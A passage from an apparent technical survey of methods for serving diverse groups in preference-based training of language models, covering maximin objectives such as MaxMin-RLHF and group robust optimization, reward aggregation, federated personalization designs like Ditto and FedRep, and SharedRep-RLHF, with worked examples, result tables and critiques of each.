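The method therefore doesn't need demographic labels, but the data must identify which comparisons came from the same person. The tests on Tulu 2, a model with 7 billion parameters, used 60 simulated training annotators in two groups. The first stage sorted all users correctly after four rounds.

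The table gives win rates against the original Tulu 2, as before, but now covers both groups in each of the three pairs and adds MaxMin-RLHF. The single-reward policies were trained on mixtures in which the first group was as large as the second (1:1) or ten times as large (10:1).

| Group | MaxMin-RLHF | Single reward, 1:1 | Single reward, 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1A | 57.5% | 56.0% | 55.1% |
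| P1B | 60.0% | 52.0% | 45.1% |
| P2A | 54.5% | 53.7% | 54.0% |
| P2B | 56.0% | 54.0% | 46.0% |
| P3A | 57.8% | 55.9% | 56.0% |
| P3B | 55.6% | 52.6% | 45.0% |

The largest gap is for P1B at 10:1, 60.0% against 45.1%. It probably overstates what the maximin objective contributes, because Chakraborty and colleagues describe learning the separate reward models from an even mix of annotators. Compared with a single reward model learned from an even mix, P1B gains 8 points and the other five groups gain between 1 and 3, where each of the 50 test prompts accounts for 2 points.

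Still, MaxMin-RLHF did better than the evenly mixed policy for all six groups, so these tests show no sign that helping one group hurt the other. In the film-review experiment, it also produced reviews that were both positive and short, which single-reward training had failed to do.

### Group robust preference optimization

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, reach the worst-served group without training reward models. They start from the loss of Direct Preference Optimization, which for one comparison is

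ℓ = −log σ(β · [log(π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected))]).

The loss on a comparison falls as fine-tuning makes the chosen answer more likely, relative to the rejected one, than it was under the starting model. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all comparisons. Group robust preference optimization averages the loss within each group and minimizes the highest of these averages.

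Each group has a weight λ. At every step the algorithm draws a comparison at random, and if it came from group g, it multiplies that group's weight by

exp(η · ℓ · N / N_g),

where η is a step size, N the total number of comparisons and N_g the number from group g. It then rescales the weights so that they add up to one, and updates the policy in proportion to the group's new weight. Groups whose losses have been high over the whole of training gain influence, and the factor N / N_g keeps small groups from falling behind merely because the algorithm draws them less often.

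Ramesh and colleagues also add the group's name or description to the prompt, so the single model can give groups with conflicting preferences different answers to the same question. Training for the worst-served group determines how much of the model's capacity and attention each group gets, but no group has to accept another's answer. However, someone has to tell the model which group a user belongs to.

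In simulations, the method had a lower worst-group loss than either ordinary training or weighting groups by the inverse of their size. Inverse weighting had no effect when two groups were the same size but one was harder to learn.

Ramesh and colleagues tested the robust method on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. For each question, they treated a country's most popular answer as chosen and a random other answer as rejected. On Gemma-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, the method reduced the loss of the worst-served country and narrowed the gap between the best-served and worst-served countries. It did so by shifting weight to the two countries that the model had served worst before preference training. If Ramesh and colleagues number the countries in the order they list them, these two are Egypt and Japan, and Japan supplied the most data.

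They concede that the maximin objective may be too conservative and lower average performance, and they offer a version with a parameter that balances the worst-served group's performance against the average. They also report no significant advantage over ordinary training when groups are similar in size and difficulty.

### Combining rewards with a single parameter

When several groups score the same answer, the developer has to turn their scores into one reward. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, use a family of rules with one parameter, α:

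R = (1/α) · log[(1/N) · Σᵢ exp(α · rᵢ)],

where N is now the number of groups. At α = 0 the rule is the plain average. As α falls toward minus infinity it approaches the lowest score, and as α rises toward plus infinity it approaches the highest. For two groups with scores of 0.2 and 0.8, the combined reward is 0.50 at α = 0, 0.46 at α = −1 and 0.27 at α = −10.

The rule gives a higher result when any group's score rises, and the result doesn't depend on which group has which score. Adding the same constant to every group's score leaves the ranking of answers unchanged. With a negative α, the rule also gives a higher result when the same total is divided more equally among the groups. Park and colleagues fix α before training and use the same value for every group.

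### Adaptive weights

Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, replace the single α with a weight for each group, which changes during training. They developed the idea further in *APPA*, published in April 2026. The server keeps a running history h of each group's scores, and in APPA each update takes 80% of the old history and 20% of the latest average score. The weights are

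λ_g = exp((1 − h_g) / T) / Σₖ exp((1 − hₖ) / T), with T = 0.1.

Take two groups with histories of 0.70 and 0.80. Their exponents are 3 and 2, so the weights are e³ / (e³ + e²) ≈ 0.73 and 0.27. A lag of 0.1 therefore makes a group's weight 2.7 times as large. The combined reward for an answer is

R = log[(1/N) · Σ_g exp(λ_g · r_g)].

This looks like the rule of Park and colleagues but behaves more like an average. For small z, exp(z) is close to 1 + z and log(1 + z) is close to z, so

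R ≈ log[1 + (1/N) · Σ_g λ_g · r_g] ≈ (1/N) · Σ_g λ_g · r_g.

If the two groups score an answer at 0.6 and 0.9, the exact reward is 0.345 and the approximate reward is 0.340. The constant 1/N has little effect because training rescales the rewards before each update. So the method is close to ordinary averaging with larger weights for groups that have done badly so far. The exponential form itself adds little protection for the worst-served group. All its exponents are positive, and in the family of Park and colleagues, positive exponents favor the highest score.

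Both versions return to a plain average once the groups' scores are nearly equal, which the 2025 experiments defined as a fairness index of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. On two of the main measures for predicting countries' answers, the model's index was already 0.97 or higher before reinforcement learning, so the adaptive weights may rarely have been used. This would explain why adaptive and average training often gave almost identical results. In one ranking test where they differed, the adaptive method had a higher average score (0.61 against 0.58) but a lower score for the worst-served country (0.45 against 0.47). Srewa and colleagues suggest that the survey data may be unusually easy to reconcile across countries.

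APPA raises the threshold to 0.99, which keeps the adaptive weights active for most of training. Its clients are countries in one set of tests and, in the other, US demographic groups such as Protestants, conservatives and people in the South. The models are Qwen3-0.6B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B. Each model reads a survey question and either gives a probability for every answer or ranks the answers. The prompt refers to "a typical group" without naming one, so the model gives the same reply for every client.

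A selection of the results follows. Each cell gives the average score across groups, then the score of the worst-served group.

| Test | Averaging | Minimum | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, ranking, Gemma | 0.469 / 0.359 | 0.475 / 0.420 | 0.511 / 0.461 |
| Countries, probabilities, Llama | 0.826 / 0.802 | 0.826 / 0.801 | 0.848 / 0.834 |
| US groups, ranking, Gemma | 0.518 / 0.309 | 0.500 / 0.312 | 0.503 / 0.315 |
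| US groups, ranking, Llama | 0.475 / 0.270 | 0.434 / 0.294 | 0.499 / 0.285 |

*APPA* reports gains of up to 28% over averaging for the worst-served group, which matches the first row (0.461 against 0.359). The original Gemma scored 0.434 for its worst-served country on this test. Supervised fine-tuning on the most common answers lowered the score to 0.329, and reinforcement learning with averaging raised it only to 0.359. Most of APPA's improvement during reinforcement learning therefore recovered what supervised fine-tuning had lost, and its final score is about 6% above the original model's.

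Training on the minimum sometimes did better than APPA. It gave the worst-served US group a higher score in the last row of the table. It also gave a higher average score, 0.823 against 0.780, when Qwen3-0.6B predicted the answer probabilities of US groups. *APPA* attributes this to the model's small size.

Training on the minimum often leaves the worst-served group with a lower score than APPA does, probably because the minimum baseline takes the lowest score separately for each question, whereas the final test averages each group's scores over all questions. Suppose one country scores 0.2 on the first question and 0.9 on the second, and another country scores the reverse. The minimum is 0.2 on both questions, although each country averages 0.55. MaxMin-RLHF instead picks the group with the lowest overall score, so comparisons with the minimum baseline don't show that APPA would beat MaxMin-RLHF.

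A more serious problem is that APPA uses the same model's predictions to train the policy and to score it. Many countries never answered many of the questions, so APPA fills the gaps with PluralLLM, a model that predicts each group's answers from a few examples. If PluralLLM is wrong about a group, a policy that copies the error still gets a high score for that group, even on new questions.

### Objections and replies

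A strict maximin update follows one group's preferences and discards those reported by all the others. *APPA* criticizes both MaxMin-RLHF and group robust preference optimization for this. However, group robust preference optimization keeps a positive weight on every group, and in MaxMin-RLHF the worst-served group can change from one update to the next, so other groups can also influence training.

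The objection is stronger when one group always stays last. Under strict maximin, any gain to that group justifies any loss to the others, as long as none of them falls below it. In the census example, it would justify 6,000 extra errors as well as 656. Few egalitarians would go that far, and a finite q or APPA's weights let them give priority to the badly served without ignoring everyone else. They then have to decide how much priority to give, which the theory doesn't specify.

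Maximin also needs the groups' scores to share a scale, but comparisons don't show where each group's zero lies. The effect can be large. Recall the group that prefers A 70% of the time and the one that prefers it 20% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first scores A above B by 0.85, and the second scores B above A by 1.39. Without a KL penalty, the maximin policy then depends entirely on where the developer puts the zeros:

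| Where each group's zero lies | Share of replies giving A |
|---|---|
| At its less preferred answer | 62% |
| Midway between the two answers | 50% |
| At its preferred answer | 38% |

Egalitarians can reply that some scores share a scale. APPA's run from 0 to 1 and measure how closely the model's answer matches a group's own. But a low score doesn't always mean that the model serves a group poorly. In the example of Mohri and colleagues, client 2 has a loss of at least 0.69 under any model, because its labels are random. Agnostic training gives client 2 the same model it would have trained alone, which makes the model worse for client 1. Similarly, a group whose members disagree with each other may look badly served under any policy.

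One remedy is to measure how far each group falls short of its own best possible result. Under averaging, client 1 falls short by 0.29 and client 2 by only 0.14, so client 1 is the worst-served. Minimizing the larger shortfall means predicting label 1 with probability 0.8, which is further from the agnostic answer of 0.5 than the averaged answer of 0.75 is. So the choice of measure can change which group a maximin method protects.

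The last worry is that one extreme group could dominate the model's training. A group that dislikes every answer acceptable to the others will always be the worst served, and strict maximin gives it the same priority whether it makes up 30% of the population or 0.1%. Softer weights limit its influence only while the gaps between groups are small. With eight clients, seven of which have a history of 0.80, APPA's formula gives the eighth 28% of the weight if its history is 0.70, but 95% if its history is 0.30.

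Groups may also have a reason to exaggerate how badly the model serves them. In APPA, each group calculates its own rewards, and the server never sees the data behind them. A group that reported all its rewards 0.1 too low would eventually multiply its weight relative to the others by 2.7, without changing its ranking of the answers.

The KL penalty offers some protection because it keeps any group from pulling the policy far from its starting point. A developer can also limit the weights directly. Mohri and colleagues restrict the mixtures the adversary can choose from, so a developer could, for instance, cap each group's weight at three times its share of the data. A group with 0.1% of the data would then get at most 0.3% of the weight. This would limit an extreme group's influence, but it would also leave a small, badly served group with almost as little influence as it has under averaging.

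## Third view: a shared model with a separate part for each group

Supporters of the third view let the model differ between groups, so a developer doesn't have to decide who loses when two groups want opposite answers. They argue that the model should learn what the groups have in common from all of their data, and learn the rest separately for each group. Two groups may disagree about how blunt an answer should be, but both need a model that knows grammar and facts, and a small group has too little data to teach it those alone.

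Federated learning researchers call this approach personalization. Four designs from 2021 or earlier are still commonly used for comparison, and they differ in what is shared and what is separate. Researchers have since adapted such designs to preferences, but most of the evidence comes from image and short-text classification.

### Fine-tuning the global model

The simplest design is local fine-tuning, which *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) defines as further training of the finished global model on each client's own data. Client k starts from the global model, v = w, and repeats the step

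v ← v − η · ∇Fₖ(v),

where Fₖ is the client's loss and η the step size. The length of this extra training determines how personal the model becomes. Take a model with a single parameter, whose best value is 0 for the clients together and 1 on client k's data, and let the client's loss be ½(v − 1)². With η = 0.1, each step covers a tenth of the remaining distance, so the client's model reaches 0.41 after 5 steps, 0.65 after 10 and 0.88 after 20. If the client never stops, it ends up with the local model.

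When a model has more parameters than data points, many parameter values fit the local data equally well, and training tends to find values near its starting point. A model fine-tuned from the global model therefore tends to stay close to it. *Federated Asymptotics* (2021) analyses this case for linear regression and shows that fine-tuning with a penalty on large changes performs better than both the global model and purely local training.

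Clients can also fine-tune only part of the network. The head is the last layer, which turns the network's internal description of an input into an answer, and the body is all the layers before it. In tests on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs of 100 kinds of object, *FedBABU* (2021) found that fine-tuning the whole network after FedAvg worked better than fine-tuning the head or the body alone.

The main danger is overfitting. Chen, Ghoukasian and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, compared six versions of fine-tuning on seven datasets. As clients trained longer, accuracy on their own data rose or held steady while accuracy on other clients' data fell. Lower learning rates, sparser updates and a penalty on distance from the global model all failed to stop the decline. A two-stage version, in which each client trains only the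 head and then the whole network, did better. The shared features change less because the head already fits the client's data when the rest of the network starts training.

Such a decline is bad for a hospital, which wants a model that also works for patients unlike its current ones. The decline is less clearly a fault when two groups contradict each other, because a model that fits one group's answers must score worse on the other's.

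### Mixing a local and a global model

Deng, Kamani and Mahdavi (2020), in *Adaptive Personalized Federated Learning*, proposed a method known as APFL, which gives each client a weighted mixture of two models:

m = α · v + (1 − α) · w.

Here w is the global model, v the client's local model, and α a weight between 0 and 1 that each client learns for itself. One round runs as follows:

1. Each sampled client trains its copy of w, as in FedAvg.
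2. It also trains v, but measures the loss of the mixture m rather than of v alone.
3. It updates the weight by α ← α − η · ⟨v − w, ∇Fₖ(m)⟩. The inner product is negative when a move from w toward v would lower the loss, and α then rises.
4. It returns only its copy of w for the server to average.

Deng and colleagues prove a bound on the mixture's error of the form

2(1 − α)² · G + 2α² · L.

G grows with the difference between the client's data and the average client's. L shrinks as the client gets more data. The bound is lowest at α = G / (G + L). With G = 0.1 and L = 0.3, the client should take a quarter of its model from v. If its data were unusual enough to raise G to 0.9, with L unchanged, the best share would be three quarters.

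In practice clients don't know G, so they learn α during training. But they learn it from the training loss, which a local model can lower by memorizing its data. A client can even undo the mixing by adjusting its local model. In the one-parameter example with α = 0.25, the client can set v to 4, and 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 0 = 1, the value it would have reached by training alone. *Ditto* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2020) cites this weakness of mixing methods as a reason for a different design.

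Deng and colleagues tested APFL on CIFAR-10, another set of photographs, giving each of 100 clients two of the ten classes. On the clients' own data, the global model reached 32.5% accuracy, fine-tuned copies of it reached 83.2%, and APFL reached between 88.7% and 89.3%. Learning α gave the lowest training loss, but fixing it at 0.25 gave slightly higher accuracy on new data.

### A penalty for leaving the global model

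Ditto, whose first author also led the work on q-fair federated learning, trains a global model w* and a personal model for each client. The personal model minimizes

Fₖ(v) + (λ/2) · ‖v − w*‖².

The penalty λ works like a spring between the two models. In each round, a sampled client trains a copy of the global model and returns the update, as in FedAvg. It then trains its personal model for a few steps of

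v ← v − η · [∇Fₖ(v) + λ · (v − w)],

and keeps the result to itself. Because the personal models never affect the global one, a developer can replace FedAvg with another way of training the global model, including the maximin objective.

In the one-parameter example, the client minimizes ½(v − 1)² + (λ/2) · v². Setting the derivative to zero gives (v − 1) + λv = 0, so v = 1 / (1 + λ).

| λ | Personal model |
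|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (the local model) |
| 0.1 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.09 |
| toward infinity | toward 0 (the global model) |

Ten steps of fine-tuning gave 0.65, the same result as a λ of about 0.54, so stopping early has much the same effect as penalizing distance.

If 1 were exactly what the client needed, λ = 0 would be best. But the client knows its optimum only from a sample. Suppose single observations scatter around the client's true optimum with variance σ², the client has n of them, and clients' true optima scatter around the global one with variance τ². If we treat the global optimum as known, the expected squared error of the personal model is

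(λ²τ² + σ²/n) / (1 + λ)².

The first term is the cost of pulling the client toward the others, and the second is the cost of trusting its noisy data. The sum is smallest at λ = σ² / (nτ²), which is also what Li and colleagues derive for this case. With σ² = 10 and τ² = 1, clients of different sizes compare as follows:

| Samples | Best λ | Error of local model | Error of global model | Error at best λ |
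|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.83 |

A large λ therefore works better for a client with few or inconsistent observations, provided the client resembles the others. The penalty barely helps a client that has plenty of data.

### Accuracy, variance and attacks

Li and colleagues designed Ditto to both serve clients evenly and withstand sabotage. In their experiments, some clients trained on false labels, and others sent the server oversized harmful updates to dominate the average. The table gives average accuracy on the honest clients' own data, in percent, with the standard deviation across those clients in brackets. The "fair" method succeeds q-fair learning and, like it, gives more weight to badly served clients.

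| Data and attack | Global | Local | Fair | Ditto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing images, no attack | 91.1 (8) | 87.6 (10) | 90.9 (7) | 94.3 (6) |
| Clothing images, 80% of clients with false labels | 75.3 (13) | 87.9 (10) | 54.7 (11) | 90.7 (10) |
| Handwriting, no attack | 80.4 (11) | 62.8 (15) | 80.9 (11) | 83.4 (9) |
| Handwriting, 50% of clients with false labels | 72.7 (12) | 62.7 (14) | 56.2 (13) | 76.2 (11) |
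| Handwriting, 20% of clients with oversized updates | 31.4 (13) | 62.0 (14) | 29.9 (11) | 61.3 (13) |

Without an attack, Ditto was on average 5 points more accurate than the fair method across all datasets, with about 10% lower variance between clients. Under attack, it beat the strongest defence designed for a single model by about 6 points on average. In the last row, Ditto only matched local training because the global model was nearly useless.

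The fair method's collapse is relevant to the second view because a method that favours badly served clients gives more weight to any client with high losses. That includes saboteurs with false labels as well as honest groups with extreme preferences. A server that receives only updates may not be able to distinguish the two. Under Ditto, such a group can still distort the global model, but the other groups' own models can move away from it.

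These tests favored Ditto in one way, because Li and colleagues assumed that clients could tell whether an attack was strong and let them choose from smaller values of λ if it was. Ditto's advantage over plain fine-tuning was also modest. In a separate comparison without an attack, Ditto scored 83.6% on handwriting and plain fine-tuning scored 81.5%. On photographs of celebrities, they scored 91.4% and 91.2%.

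### A shared representation with a head for each client

The other three designs give every client a full-sized model of its own. FedRep, which Collins, Hassani and colleagues (2021), in *Exploiting Shared Representations for Personalized Federated Learning*, introduced, splits the network instead. All clients share the body φ, and client i has its own small head hᵢ:

min over φ of (1/n) · Σᵢ [min over hᵢ of Fᵢ(hᵢ ∘ φ)],

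where n is now the number of clients. In each round, a sampled client holds φ fixed and trains its head for many steps, ten passes over its data in the experiments. It then holds the head fixed, trains φ for one to five passes, and returns only φ for the server to average.

Suppose the shared body measures how formal an answer is. One group likes formality, so its head gives formality a weight of +1. An equally large group dislikes it, so that group's head gives it a weight of −1. A single averaged head would give formality a weight of 0 and satisfy neither group. With separate heads, each group gets the answers it wants, and data from both groups helps the model recognize formality. Groups with opposite preferences can therefore still gain from training together, as long as their preferences concern the same features.

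Collins and colleagues calculate the gain for a linear model whose inputs have d dimensions and whose body must find k useful combinations of them. A client training alone needs on the order of d examples, but when n clients train together, each needs only on the order of d/n + log n. For d = 1,000 and n = 100, that is about 15 examples instead of 1,000. These figures leave out constants, which can be large because the full requirement also grows with the cube of k. A client that arrives after training needs only on the order of k examples, since it has only its head to learn.

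On images and tweets, FedRep beat fine-tuned FedAvg in six of seven settings. It led by two points or less in five of them and by six points in the other, on handwriting. However, Collins and colleagues fine-tuned only the head of the FedAvg model, and judging by the findings of *FedBABU*, fine-tuning the whole network would probably have worked better.

### How the designs have held up

*Federated Ensemble Learning with Progressive Model Personalization* (Emrani, Najafi and Motahari, 2026) found plain fine-tuning hard to beat in a broad comparison with 100 clients. The table gives accuracy in percent for five of the paper's eight settings.

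| Data | Local | FedAvg | Fine-tuned FedAvg | Ditto | FedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 of 10 classes per client | 81.7 | 56.2 | 86.6 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| CIFAR-10, uneven mix of classes | 61.2 | 65.9 | 75.2 | 68.8 | 69.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 of 100 classes per client | 36.1 | 34.3 | 54.8 | 53.1 | 40.8 |
| Handwritten letters, 10 of 26 per client | 72.4 | 82.0 | 89.3 | 91.2 | 77.4 |
| Tweets, divided by author | 71.1 | 65.2 | 74.2 | 73.7 | 74.5 |

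Fine-tuned FedAvg beat both local training and the global model in all eight settings, which supports the central claim of the third view. It also beat Ditto in five of the eight and FedRep in seven. FedPer, an older method that trains the head and the body together, beat FedRep every time, although Collins and colleagues had found the reverse. *Global Federated Learning Strategies for Building Efficient Personalized Models* (2026) reports a similar result for fine-tuning. On CIFAR-100, its method of training a better global model and then fine-tuning it beat FedPer, FedRep and Ditto in every setting.

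APFL's record is mixed. In *Local Performance vs. Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Hussaini, Theiß and Stein, 2025), it was usually the most accurate method with 10 clients. With 100 clients on CIFAR-10, with uneven classes and amounts of data, APFL fell to 19.6%, while local training reached 47.3% and fine-tuned FedAvg 65.1%. Guessing among ten classes would score 10%, so APFL's training probably failed. Hussaini and colleagues used the original APFL paper's settings without tuning them, including a learning rate 100 times the one they used for FedAvg. The result is evidence that APFL is fragile, but only weak evidence against mixing in general.

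Gains this large may not carry over to differences in values. A client with two CIFAR-10 classes needs a model that can tell cats from trucks, for example, while the global model has to choose among ten classes. Much of the 30-point gain from fine-tuning in the first row therefore comes from learning which labels the client uses. The clients don't disagree about what any picture shows. On tweets, where clients are real authors, the gain was 9 points.

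### Whose λ?

Researchers usually give every client the same λ and choose it by average results. The *Motley* (2022) benchmark tried seven values and chose 0.01 for all clients in its vehicle sensor dataset and 1 for all clients in its school dataset. *pFedSOP* (2025) considered only three values for Ditto. *Convergence-Privacy-Fairness Trade-Off in Personalized Federated Learning* (Zhao, Cui and colleagues, 2025) also uses one λ for all clients, in a version of Ditto that adds noise for privacy.

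A value of λ that is right for the typical client can hurt the others. In the earlier example, λ = 1 is best for the client with 10 samples. The client with 100 samples gets an error of 0.28, nearly three times what it would get by training alone. The client with two samples gets an error of 1.5, compared with 1 from the unmodified global model.

Li and colleagues let each client choose its own λ by testing a few values on held-out data. But clients with fewer than four held-out examples got a fixed value, so the clients with the noisiest local optima could not tune how much weight those optima got.

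Adjusting λ to the amount of data isn't enough either, because the formula uses the distance of a typical client from the global optimum. If a group has two samples and its true optimum is three times as far away as is typical, the formula gives λ = 5. The group's error is then 6.4, compared with 5 if it trained alone and 3.2 if λ were 0.56. A minority may have both few samples, which call for a large λ, and unusual preferences, which call for a small one. A company that holds all the preference data could tune λ for each group, but two samples are far too few to show how unusual a group is.

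### What small groups may lack

A shared body may also lack features that only a minority needs. FedRep's guarantee assumes that the clients in each round together use every feature in the body. Collins and colleagues point out that if no client uses a feature, the data may contain no information about it. A feature that only a few clients use may be hard to learn too. If 3 clients in 100 need it and each round samples 10, none of the three takes part in 73% of rounds. The body might still learn the feature, but the guarantee no longer applies. For example, if the body doesn't capture whether an answer respects a religious rule about food, a head can't learn to reward answers that do.

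The obvious remedy is to make the separate part larger, but that requires more data from each group. Emrani and colleagues prove a bound on error which, for a single split network, is roughly

√(C_shared / (K·n)) + √(C_personal / n),

where the two C terms measure the complexity of each part, K is the number of clients and n their average amount of data. The data of all clients help to train the shared part, but each separate part has only its own client's. The average here is a harmonic mean, which small clients pull down sharply. If nine clients have 1,000 examples each and a tenth has 20, the ordinary mean is 902 and the harmonic mean is 169.

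Their experiments support this. On CIFAR-10 with five classes per client, accuracy fell from 76.4% with one personal layer to 73.9% with two and 68.0% with three. Their own method, which makes more layers personal in stages but shrinks them to limit overfitting, reached 77.6%.

Naseer, Azhar and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Predicts Protection*, tested personalization for clients with almost no data. Ten clients fine-tuned pretrained language models to classify texts, and the smallest client typically had about 20 examples. For the worst-served client, Ditto closed only 4% to 12% of the gap between training alone and FedAvg. Varying λ from 0.1 to 10 made little difference. A large enough λ should in principle close the gap, but only by making the personal model match the global one.

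They scored each client's model on test data from all clients, because a client with a single class could otherwise get a perfect score by always predicting that class. A personal model therefore lost points for mistakes on texts that its own client might never see. Those mistakes matter less to a group that only wants its own preferences respected, but 20 examples would be little data for learning those preferences too. In the formula for the best λ, the penalty grows without limit as the amount of data from a group approaches zero, so a group that supplies no data gets the global model, trained on everyone else's preferences.

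## The third view applied to language models

In a language model, the part specific to one group can be very small. It can be a few weights at the end of a reward model, an adapter (a small set of extra parameters inside the network), or a short list of the group's past choices that the model takes as input. Smaller parts need less data to fit, so these designs might serve groups that can't supply enough comparisons to train their own model.

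### A few weights for each group

MaxMin-RLHF protects a small group only if that group's separate reward model is accurate. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated the film-review experiment with minorities of different sizes. The majority wanted positive reviews and the minority wanted short ones. The minority's score fell as its share of the data shrank, and it needed about 20% of the data to score nearly as well as the majority. The main tests of MaxMin-RLHF probably did not show this because the separate reward models had learned from an even mix of annotators.

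SharedRep-RLHF therefore has the groups share most of the reward model. The reward of group u is

rᵤ(x, y) = φ(x, y) · B wᵤ,

where φ(x, y) is a list of d numbers that a language model produces for a prompt and an answer. The matrix B has d rows and K columns, and all groups share it. It turns the d numbers into scores on K traits. Only the K weights in wᵤ belong to group u, and they can't be negative and must add up to one.

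Suppose the traits are clarity and brevity, and an answer scores 0.9 on the first and 0.2 on the second. A group with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 scores the answer 0.69, while a group with weights of 0.2 and 0.8 scores it 0.34. Sharing the traits but keeping separate weights for each group resembles FedRep's shared body and separate heads, and it saves the most parameters when there are many groups. With d = 768, K = 8 and 60 groups, separate reward models add 46,080 parameters to the language model, or 768 per group. The shared version adds 6,624, of which 8 are specific to each group.

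Training has three steps:

1. Fit B and all the group weights together on everybody's comparisons, using the usual reward-model loss. Each comparison must carry a group label.
2. Subtract an allowance for uncertainty from the rewards, which is larger for kinds of answers that the comparisons cover poorly.
3. Train one policy for the group with the lowest resulting reward, as in MaxMin-RLHF.

SharedRep-RLHF learns a different reward model for each group, as in the third view, but it gives every group the same policy, as in the second.

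### How far the theory goes

When each group has a separate reward model, the bound on a group's estimation error shrinks in proportion to 1/√Nᵤ, where Nᵤ is the number of comparisons from that group. Mukherjee and colleagues derive a bound for SharedRep-RLHF that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons in the whole dataset. For a group that supplies 100 of 10,000 comparisons, the SharedRep-RLHF bound is a tenth of the separate-model bound, ignoring differences in the constants and in how the two bounds measure error.

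This result is too optimistic. The new bound doesn't depend on Nᵤ, so it would apply even to a group that supplied no comparisons, although no data would then determine that group's weights. The proof mistakenly counts every comparison as evidence about each group's error, whichever group made it. More realistically, the error in B should shrink as the whole dataset grows, while the error in wᵤ should shrink as the group's own data grows. A small group would still gain, because 8 weights take far fewer comparisons to learn than 768.

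A second theorem concerns how many comparisons the maximin objective needs. Training has to identify the worst-served group correctly, and Mukherjee and colleagues show that this is the group whose own best policy spreads its probability most widely over answers. The number of comparisons that guarantees a correct identification grows roughly as 1/Δ⁴, where Δ is the gap in spread between that group and the next, so halving the gap multiplies that number by about 16.

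### Film reviews, school mathematics and dialogue

Mukherjee and colleagues tested the method on three tasks, each with two simulated groups. They trained GPT-2 as the policy on a new version of the film-review task, in which the majority wanted short reviews and the minority wanted reviews that were positive (70% of its score) and short (30%). For the mathematics task, the policy was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Correctness made up 20% of each group's score, and the remaining 80% rewarded brevity for the majority and elaborate, step-by-step explanation for the minority.

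The table gives the minority's average score under each method.

| Minority's share | Films, MaxMin-RLHF | Films, SharedRep-RLHF | Maths, MaxMin-RLHF | Maths, SharedRep-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

A maximin policy trained on the groups' true scores, which no real developer would have, gave the minority a score of 0.808 on films and 0.415 on mathematics. With a 1% minority, SharedRep-RLHF closed a little under half the gap between MaxMin-RLHF and that policy in both tasks. On films, it also raised the majority's average score at every minority share, from 0.445 to 0.693 when the minority was 1%.

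In mathematics, the advantage reverses once the minority supplies 15% of the data, and MaxMin-RLHF scores higher for the minority. Mukherjee and colleagues say this gain comes at the majority's expense. Their claim fits the results at 20%, where the majority scored 0.522 under MaxMin-RLHF and 0.599 under SharedRep-RLHF, but not those at 15%, where the majority also scored slightly higher under MaxMin-RLHF (0.538 against 0.530).

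A likelier reason is the trade-off that Ditto's penalty also balances. As a group supplies more data, it gains less from shared features, but those features are still biased toward the majority's preferences. In mathematics, the majority prefers brevity, which is nearly the opposite of what the minority wants. For films, both groups like short reviews, and sharing still helped at 20%.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the minority's score under SharedRep-RLHF fell from 0.310 to 0.270 as the minority's share of the data grew. Its score under MaxMin-RLHF also fell by almost half as that share rose from 1% to 5%, then recovered. These swings suggest that chance differences between training runs explain part of the pattern.

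It is also unclear how much the shared matrix contributed. Each task had only two groups, and K was 2 or 16. When K is at least the number of groups, B can hold all of each group's weights in a separate column. The shared design can then represent anything that separate reward models could learn, and for fixed features both have the same best fit to the data. The gains on films and mathematics must therefore come from the way training approaches that fit, or from sharing the network underneath. A test with many groups and a small K would better show the matrix's contribution.

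The dialogue task used TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. The minority cared only about helpfulness, and the majority mostly about harmlessness. With a 1% minority, SharedRep-RLHF raised the minority's score from −0.038 to 0.017, but it lowered the majority's from −0.119 to −0.329. The majority scored lower than the minority under both methods, so SharedRep-RLHF did worse on this task by the maximin standard.

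### Predicting a group's answers from examples

A group's own part need not contain any parameters. *Group Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023) trains a single predictor that infers a group's other preferences from a few known ones. The predictor is a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, and it works alongside an unchanged language model. Despite the similar name, the method is unrelated to group robust preference optimization.

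For each question and possible answer, the language model produces an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. The group's preference for that answer is a number, such as the fraction of its members who chose it in a survey. Training repeats these steps:

1. Pick a training group at random.
2. Split its questions at random into examples and targets, varying the number of examples.
3. Show the predictor the embeddings and preferences for the examples, but only the embeddings for the targets.
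4. Adjust the predictor to make the group's true preferences on the targets more probable.

Because the groups keep changing, the predictor can't succeed by memorizing one group's opinions. It has to learn how opinions are related, for instance what a group's views on gun laws suggest about its views on climate policy. It can then predict a new group's opinions from a few examples, without further training.

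Zhao and colleagues tested this on survey answers from real people in 22 US demographic groups and 14 countries. They used embeddings from Alpaca-7B and Llama2-13B-chat, and gave the predictor 15 or 20 examples from each new group. Its predictions matched the groups' answers better than any alternative, beating the runner-up by an average of 7.1% for the US groups and 8.4% for the countries. The runner-up, a language model fine-tuned to use such examples in its prompt, took about 4.7 times as long to train.

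Training a separate reward model for each group did worse than fine-tuning the language model on that group's answers, probably because the reward model overfitted the 15 or 20 examples. An ordinary language model made worse predictions for US groups with the examples in its prompt than without them.

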